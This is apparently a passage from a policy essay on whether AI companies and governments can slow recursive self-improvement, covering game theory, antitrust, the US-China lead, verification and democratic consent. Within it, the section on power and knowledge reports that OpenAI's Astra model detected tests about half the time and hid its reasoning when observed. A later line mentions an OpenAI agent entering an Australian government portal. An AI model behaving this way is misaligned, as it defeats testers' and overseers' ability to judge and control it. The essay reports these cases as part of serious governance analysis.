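### What the game leaves out

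Real players disagree about the risk. Suppose A estimates *r* at 1.5 and B estimates it at 0.25. B will start whatever A does. If a second start adds no damage, A then does best by starting too, so the less worried player in effect decides for both.

Conitzer also assumes that a player who holds back loses nothing by being second. He notes that one could argue for a positive or negative number here and says that it does not affect his argument, but a large enough loss changes the game. For example, when *r* = 1.5 and damage adds up, neither player should start under his assumption. But if falling behind lowers a player's payoff by a further 1 and B starts, A gets −2 by starting too and −2.5 by holding back, so it becomes stable for both to start. A government that fears military defeat might put the loss from falling behind far above 1.

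Restraint also gets harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose there are five developers in the flammable house at *r* = 1.5, and each thinks that each of the others is 90 per cent likely to hold back. The chance that at least one of the other four starts is then about 34 per cent, just over the one-third limit, so each would do better to start.

Finally, there may be no single point at which a company decides to go ahead. It can move towards full RSI in many small steps, and its rivals may not see them. Conitzer points out that people could create a clear decision point by defining a red line. Others would have to be able to see when a company crossed it.

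### What the companies have said and done

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, the heads of three rival companies backed him. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported the idea, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In July, senior employees of several leading companies had signed a statement in which they described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI research.

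If these statements are sincere, all the companies would prefer a slower race, which rules out the harmless version of the game. Since making them, OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some training. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, as Tech Trenches notes, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Customers have therefore seen little sign of a slowdown. This doesn't prove that anyone was insincere, because we can't tell from releases how fast a company is training its next model.

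80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* explains that companies face commercial pressure because every week one holds back, a rival can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. It also reports that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe.

Companies may, however, lose less by holding back than they fear. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic still went public in November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning that news of its six-week training delay broke, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, according to Tech Trenches.

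Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that a draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves.

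The planned authority would be weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The authority would have no government oversight, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its rules. 李 reports that the founders don't expect to assess Meta or most developers of downloadable models in the first round. The tests would also come just before release, which may be too late to cover a model's work on its successor. The authority could make information about safety more reliable, which would help in the flammable house, but it has no announced power to stop a company that prefers to race.

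### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

An agreement on pace might also be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, and a joint promise to improve models more slowly looks rather similar. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that existing legal protection for joint research would only partly cover such a promise.

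Six days after the executives' statements, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to hold back progress and so made the subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. A binding deal may be hard to prove from an essay and three approving replies, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage any firmer agreement.

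The antitrust risk of cooperation depends heavily on its form. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which outsiders test models, developers tell one another when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and those who have paused resume only once certain safety thresholds are met. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure alone, the scheme raises little antitrust concern. A contract that commits them all to pause would carry more antitrust risk but be more dependable.

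Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies needn't wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules behind a waiver, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. The concern is reasonable, because companies that jointly set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

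Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities, who currently offer little. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by this summer, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A policy statement from 2014 lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq points out that it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. One of the Chamber's experts doubts that authorities may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by appealing to public safety.

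Existing law thus seems to leave the most room for sharing warnings and test methods, and the least for an agreement on speed. Companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. They could also avoid the legal problem by slowing down separately and letting outside evaluators publish the evidence. That could be enough if each company wants to hold back whenever the others do. If each would rather race even when the others hold back, they need a rule from outside, such as the limits on capability growth in the draft SAFE AI Act. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei considers regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

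### How much time the American lead would buy

American law could stop the race between American companies but not the race with China. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed ones on benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American companies have stronger models they haven't released, so comparisons of public models may understate the gap.

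However sharply the United States slows down, the delay it can gain before China draws level equals the lead it began with, provided China keeps up its pace. Suppose both countries have been progressing at the same pace, and the United States slows to a fraction *x* of it. A lead of *L* months then lasts *L*/(1 − *x*) months. At half speed, a six-month lead lasts a year, and by the end of that year American progress is six months behind where it would have been. If the United States stops completely, the lead lasts only six months, but the delay is still six months.

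On Amodei's estimate, the United States could therefore gain six to twelve months by slowing down on its own. The legal waiting period he proposes fits within that time, since Lifland expects it to cause a delay of at most about five months. But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels, and a delay that long would use up the whole lead or more. This helps explain why he also wants tighter controls on chip exports, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out these proposals.

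The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese developers rely on American models for training data and on American research for ideas, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer. Mowshowitz thinks that China would find it harder to advance the frontier than to follow it, and that the American lead is therefore larger than Amodei thinks. Differences in computing power lend this view some support. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

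Downloadable models make any limit harder to maintain, wherever they come from. If they are three to seven months behind closed models, anyone with enough chips could try to build a successor with one within a year of a closed model becoming good enough to do so. A serious attempt would still require a great deal of computing power, so most plans for controlling the process rely on controlling chips.

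### Hotlines, declarations and the missing signatures

Neither government has shown much interest in a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. *China Daily*, also state-run, wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Their criticism has some merit, because Amodei's plan would ask China to cooperate on safety while the United States tried to stop it from catching up. If Chinese leaders see an agreement as a way to keep them in second place, they will regard slowing down as a loss.

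The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI accidents. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps the White House took around a Chinese state visit in September to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit what either side builds.

Wider declarations have had the opposite problem of attracting many signatures but not the most important ones. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the Paris Call promises shared alerts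 about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year is fast for diplomacy, but if the present rate continues, the length of tasks that models can complete will grow about tenfold in that time.

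### What it would take to check a limit

Countries will not keep to a limit for long if they suspect the others of cheating. To verify a limit on AI research, they would have to do at least four things:

1. Define the forbidden activity in terms that an inspector can check, such as the share of computing power a company may use for research, or the newest model it may use to do the work.
2. Find the chips. Each country would declare its large data centres, and the others would compare the list with chip sales, electricity use and satellite images.
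3. Find out what the chips are doing. Inspectors would need records of the work and would have to rerun a random sample of it to make sure that the records were true.
4. Look for undeclared sites, with help from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

The second task looks feasible for very large sites, since Epoch AI could estimate the capacity of the one in Inner Mongolia from outside. The third is much harder, since nobody can tell from outside what the chips are being used for, and inspectors who went inside would see commercial and perhaps military secrets. Some useful experiments are also small enough to run on hardware that nobody would think to declare.

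The faster a country can gain a lead by cheating, the sooner inspectors must catch it. If two equally matched countries agree to work at half speed and one secretly continues at full speed, it gains one month on the other for every two that pass. If they had agreed to stop, it would gain a month every month, so inspectors would have half as long to notice. But a complete stop is easier to define, because any frontier training run would break it, and inspectors wouldn't have to judge how much research was too much.

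Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment on pace. They could do much of the verification inside a willing company, but every party has to trust them. The American Conservative objects that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Nothing in METR's reports suggests that it has been lenient with Anthropic. Still, a competitor might prefer a different evaluator, and China certainly would.

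### Slow down, pause or stop

Häggström believes that people on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid it, without waiting for inspectors or anyone else. He calculates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would gain at most 84 days if AI passed beyond human control after six more generations. His position is called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in *Against SURA*, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin defended it in reply.

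Häggström's policy depends on a very high estimate of the risk. If *r* were 100, a second start would need to add only one hundredth more damage to outweigh the benefit, and a company should then hold back even if its rivals had already started. But American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As with countries, a company that stopped alone would delay the frontier by no more than its lead over the next one, unless its example changed what others did. Whether it would depends on how governments, employees and rivals reacted, which is untested because no leading company has given up the race.

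The AI Futures Project wants a pause that leads to an international slowdown. Lifland proposes that the United States halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate the slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. The group believes it will take many years, rather than one or two, to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. No plausible American lead is that long, so a deal with China is close to essential.

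This plan's weak point is the wait for an answer. A full pause would use up a lead of six to twelve months in the same amount of time. Chinese leaders might take the pause as proof that the danger was real, or they might keep talking while their companies caught up. Lifland's fallback reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the United States would resume with a smaller lead.

Amodei thinks that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that we can build it safely. He believes developers can make the risk very small by making the right choices, and he compares the opposing view to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In terms of the game, he believes that a careful company reduces the total damage by joining, because it develops safeguards and pushes its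 rivals to adopt them. If that is right, Anthropic should take part whatever others do. But he also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the November essay of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such AI safely, or why he expects to notice in time if it can't. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. If Amodei said yes, his main disagreement with the AI Futures Project would be about whether China would agree and how anyone could check compliance. If he said no, better inspections and China's agreement would not change his mind, and his case would depend on showing that the work can be done safely.

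## Whose agreement is needed

In a pause that included every relevant party, those parties would usually be the companies and governments able to build a self-improving system. Most of the people who would bear the risk cannot build one and have no seat at talks about a pause. It is hard to settle whether anyone needs their agreement without distinguishing between the power to decide, the knowledge to decide well, and the right to decide for everyone else.

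### How power, knowledge and right come apart

For example, OpenAI released Astra, a model whose safety its outside testers could not vouch for. According to 80,000 Hours, this was because the model detected about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it.

OpenAI had the power to decide whether to release Astra. The testers had no say, though they had some of the best knowledge available, much of it about how little their tests could establish. The people whose computers Astra might attack if it misbehaved had neither a say nor that knowledge. OpenAI may have had other evidence that justified its confidence, but even an excellent estimate of a risk does not give a company the right to impose that risk on others.

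Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, uses the older case of the atomic bomb in *Principles for the AGI Race* to explain the principles behind his resignation. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that such a bomb was possible, but by the end of the war neither had any control over its use. Szilard and other scientists petitioned President Truman to offer Japan public terms of surrender before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him. Congress, which had the best claim to authorise the project for the public, mostly didn't know it existed.

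Saunders concludes that people facing such decisions should seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and at least involve someone without a conflict of interest. He recalls a senior OpenAI executive asking, during work on the Preparedness Framework, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a model at the Critical level of risk. The question implied that OpenAI's own view of the benefits would be enough to justify deployment.

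### The argument from imposed risk

The argument that it is not enough has five premises:

1. Building AI that develops its own successors creates some risk of catastrophe.
2. Most of the people in danger did not choose to take this risk.
3. They cannot escape it by refusing to use AI, and nobody could compensate them for the worst outcomes.
4. Anyone who exposes others to such a risk owes them a justification that they could reasonably accept.
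5. A developer's private judgement that the gamble is worthwhile is not a justification of that kind.

If all five hold, developers need permission from some body that answers to the people at risk.

Most developers accept the first premise and dispute only the size of the risk. The second and third explain why AI is unlike mountaineering, where the climber takes most of the risk and can choose not to climb. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered allowing people to do risky things as long as they compensate anyone they harm. People can compensate others for a broken window, but not for a disaster that leaves nobody to pay or receive compensation.

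The fourth premise is close to the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon, who argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that we should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject. A person who objects to a principle has to compare the burden it puts on them with the burdens the alternatives would put on others, so the theory doesn't give everyone a veto.

Some risks pass this test easily. Suppose a vaccine kills one child in a million but protects far more from a fatal disease. Every child's prospects improve, so every parent has reason to accept it, even though some child will probably die. A supporter of fast AI development could likewise argue that a small chance of catastrophe is worth accepting if AI will cure the diseases most of us would otherwise die of. However, a health authority can withdraw a vaccine after the first deaths, whereas if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be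 left to correct the mistake.

One objection is that the argument would forbid almost everything. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had to consent first. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more workable standard, under which we may expose a person to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Most pedestrians also ride in cars or buy goods that arrive by road, and they can vote on speed limits. The objection therefore defeats a demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't help an AI company much. We accept the risks of cars and aircraft under public rules, and a company that decides alone is asking for an exemption from that practice.

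The other main objection is that a slowdown would also lead to deaths, and people who are dying now did not consent to one either. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Whether this objection holds depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would save 20 million of them, so that a year's delay would lose 20 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9 should therefore support it, but not someone who thinks the total risk is below a quarter of a per cent. This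 rough calculation leaves out any benefits of AI outside medicine. It also leaves out future generations, and including them would make the case for caution much stronger.

Saunders suggests that the benefits in such comparisons might need to be ten times the harms, because the estimates are so unreliable, and that independent reviewers should check the estimates. The objection from delay doesn't really challenge the conclusion about permission. If both speed and caution cause deaths among people who had no choice, that is a reason for a public body to weigh those deaths, rather than a company with a product to sell.

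### Four kinds of agreement

"Agreement" could mean at least four things, and each answers a different need.

| Standard | What it could establish | Who could certify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | That the evidence supports a claim of safety | A scientific panel with access to company data | Experts can estimate a risk, but have no special right to accept it for others |
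| A legislature's vote | Legal permission from elected representatives | The legislature itself | It represents one country, while the risk crosses borders |
| Public support | That most people favour a course of action | Pollsters, or officials who run a referendum | Answers depend on wording and on what people know |
| Agreement among states | That governments accept a common rule | The signatories, with inspectors | One important state can refuse, and some governments do not represent their people |

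Congress represents about 4 per cent of the world's population. The Australians whose government portal an OpenAI agent entered cannot vote in American elections, so a treaty might be the only form of agreement that counts for them. The widest forum so far is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Dialogue will next meet in May 2027.

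Two well-known proposals combine these standards. One is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence. They would lift it only if there were a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and if the public strongly supported going ahead. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

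The two conditions sensibly leave scientists to judge safety and the public to decide whether to go ahead. But the Statement doesn't define either condition or specify who would decide whether it had been met. If 90 per cent of experts thought a system safe and 10 per cent expected a catastrophe, many people would call that a broad consensus, though few people would board an aircraft if a tenth of engineers expected it to crash. A body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research for governments, could report on expert opinion. It would need far more access to unpublished evidence than climate scientists do, because companies keep much of the evidence about their models private. Many of the people who know most also work for those companies.

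The Statement's prohibition also applies to superintelligence itself rather than the process of building it. A company could let each model build the next while claiming at every step that the result was not yet superintelligent. The signatories' two conditions would cover self-improvement only if they applied when a model starts work on its successor.

OpenAI's condition comes closer to that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can, "must be democratically governed". OpenAI writes that whether and how to proceed with rapid recursive self-improvement must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks".

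This could mean three quite different things:

- OpenAI tells the public what it is doing, and continues unless a law stops it.
- Congress passes binding rules, and OpenAI follows them.
- OpenAI waits until a body that represents the public has approved the work.

OpenAI has begun to do what the first reading requires. It disclosed, for example, that its research staff now use 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. It also supports the second reading, having asked for mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities. Nothing it has published commits it to the third, which is the only one that would let the public refuse before the work began. Lazar and Pascal, writing for Harvard's Ash Center, ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all, a question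 the public can decide only if it is able to refuse.

OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If the public debate is not settled by then, people will be deciding whether to use a capability that the company and its customers already rely on.

A democratic choice would also have to cover the activity and not just one model. If voters restricted only a single dangerous model, researchers could move their work to others. In the week after OpenAI put extra restrictions on Astra in August, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers offset about 85 per cent of that fall by moving work to other models.

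### What polls can authorise

In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

They are less clear about what to do, and their answers depend on the options each poll offers. Between 13 and 15 September, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults online about pausing AI development to reduce the risks. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48 per cent favoured a pause, 31 per cent wanted development to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. From 16 to 18 September, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).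 Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down. Sampling error in polls of this size is only two or three percentage points. Politicians could quote the first poll to support a pause or the second to oppose one.

A forced-choice poll shows which of two policies people prefer, but it doesn't show how many have no firm view. In June the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. Campaigners can also stretch a result. The Future of Life Institute's own poll found that 5 per cent of Americans supported the present state of unregulated development. Hardin reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the other 95 per cent would include anyone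 who wanted mild regulation or was unsure. The same poll found that 64 per cent want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which supports the Statement much more directly.

Fewer polls have asked who should decide. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which both Democrats and Republicans wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, founded the new organisation that commissioned the survey. Although they wanted this say, the same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

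A Swiss survey asked, "Who should bear the primary responsibility for the governance of AI and its impacts?" Of 734 respondents in French-speaking Switzerland, 31 per cent chose the Swiss government, 17 per cent independent bodies and 6 per cent technology companies, while 27 per cent didn't know.

Polls like these can show that a policy lacks public support, and they give legislators a good reason to act. But they can't authorise a company to start, because respondents answer only for themselves, often with little information, and nobody has appointed them to decide for others. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) describes polling as only a broad indicator of how the public may judge a proposal. The published results also concern AI in general, so a respondent who called development "about right" has not approved of models that build their successors without human direction,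 and one who chose "too fast" has not endorsed a 90-day waiting period.

### Forty people in Lausanne

A citizens' assembly tries to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about a subject and argue about it. The Swiss survey was the first stage of one, which EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. EPFL is a technical university in Lausanne, and it ran the assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025:

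1. The national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered the survey, 177 were willing to give up four days.
2. The organisers drew 40 of them by lot, weighting the draw so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and politics.
3. Over two weekends, the 40 heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues, and debated proposals in small groups and all together.
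4. They voted on the final wording and approved 20 proposals, without using AI at any point.

They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", they also called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself. None of the 20 proposals deals with AI that builds AI, although 63 per cent of the people in the survey had been very worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. An assembly that chooses its own agenda may never discuss the subject, so organisers who want its view would have to ask for it.

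The Swiss case also shows why it matters who runs the process. Only about 2.5 per cent of the people invited both answered and volunteered. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction to AI, and one of the proposals was lasting public funding for AI research at universities, with EPFL as an example. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality very highly, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI, perhaps only because they had learned more about it. But if AI companies briefed an assembly that was deciding whether to let them proceed, the public would have good reason to distrust its approval.

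Other exercises were further from the subject. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025, and compared them with control groups, but the topic was algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. The companies have run several exercises of their own. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans, and a model trained on those principles gave less biased answers in some areas. Landemore complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team still wrote the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published this January, with advice from outside experts and from the model itself. In all the company exercises, the public advised on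 how a product should behave, and the company could ignore the advice.

In their 2026 essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and the Taiwanese diplomat Audrey Tang propose a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of companies and governments. They see the race as a Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player needs to trust the others to cooperate too. They argue that evaluators hired by the companies cannot reassure a rival government. An assembly might be more credible, but it would have no power to stop anyone, and the Chinese and US governments would both have to let their citizens take part freely.

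*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller plan with some means of enforcement. A council of 100 people, chosen by lot and trained for three months, would select three sets of principles for AI models. To qualify for the relevant federal contracts, companies would have to train models on one of these sets. A similar council could set conditions for using a model to build its successor, though a company that valued faster research above government sales could decline to meet them.

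*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that citizens’ assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped set in advance.

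This suggests a reasonable way to combine the right to decide, the knowledge to judge the risk and the power to enforce a decision. Citizens could say what chance of catastrophe they would accept and for what benefits, scientists could judge whether a particular safety case meets that limit, and a legislature could make the result legally binding. The scientists' part is currently the weakest, because nobody can yet estimate the risk of a self-improving system with much confidence. Citizens who learned this might reasonably withhold their agreement until someone can.

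### Taking agreement back

People who agree to something this uncertain would want to be able to change their minds. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found in a global survey that people may accept AI agents under "recoverable conditions", where human judgement, transparency and a means of redress remain. Full recursive self-improvement could remove those conditions, because nobody would understand the work well enough to judge it.

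In 1748, David Hume argued against the theory that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He wrote that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. If hospitals, banks and laboratories come to depend on AI that only AI can maintain, the public's failure to object will be similarly weak evidence of consent.

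The advice people receive may also be less independent. Legislators and voters would probably ask AI systems whether to let the process continue, and those systems might come from the same line of models as the one under review. They could share its faults without intending to deceive anyone. In one of the Collective Intelligence Project's global surveys, reported in its *Democracy and AI*, 47 per cent of respondents said that chatbots made them feel more certain of their beliefs. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that leading models often hold more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries studied. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 62 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without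 AI, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction.

The legal default would greatly affect whose agreement is needed. If Congress permitted full RSI until further notice and later changed its mind, but the president did not, opponents would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. The president and 34 senators could therefore keep the permission in force. If the permission instead expired every year, supporters would need 60 Senate votes to renew it, so 41 senators could end it. An expiry date would sometimes let a minority stop something useful, but that seems a better risk than letting a minority prolong a process that might become impossible to reverse.

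Withdrawal is also easier if it applies only to the next model. As 80,000 Hours points out, people could go on using today's AI if companies stopped tomorrow from building anything more powerful. To keep this option open, a government could require companies to keep older models and the staff who understand them. It could also run drills to test whether a ministry or a power company can still work for a week without its newest systems.
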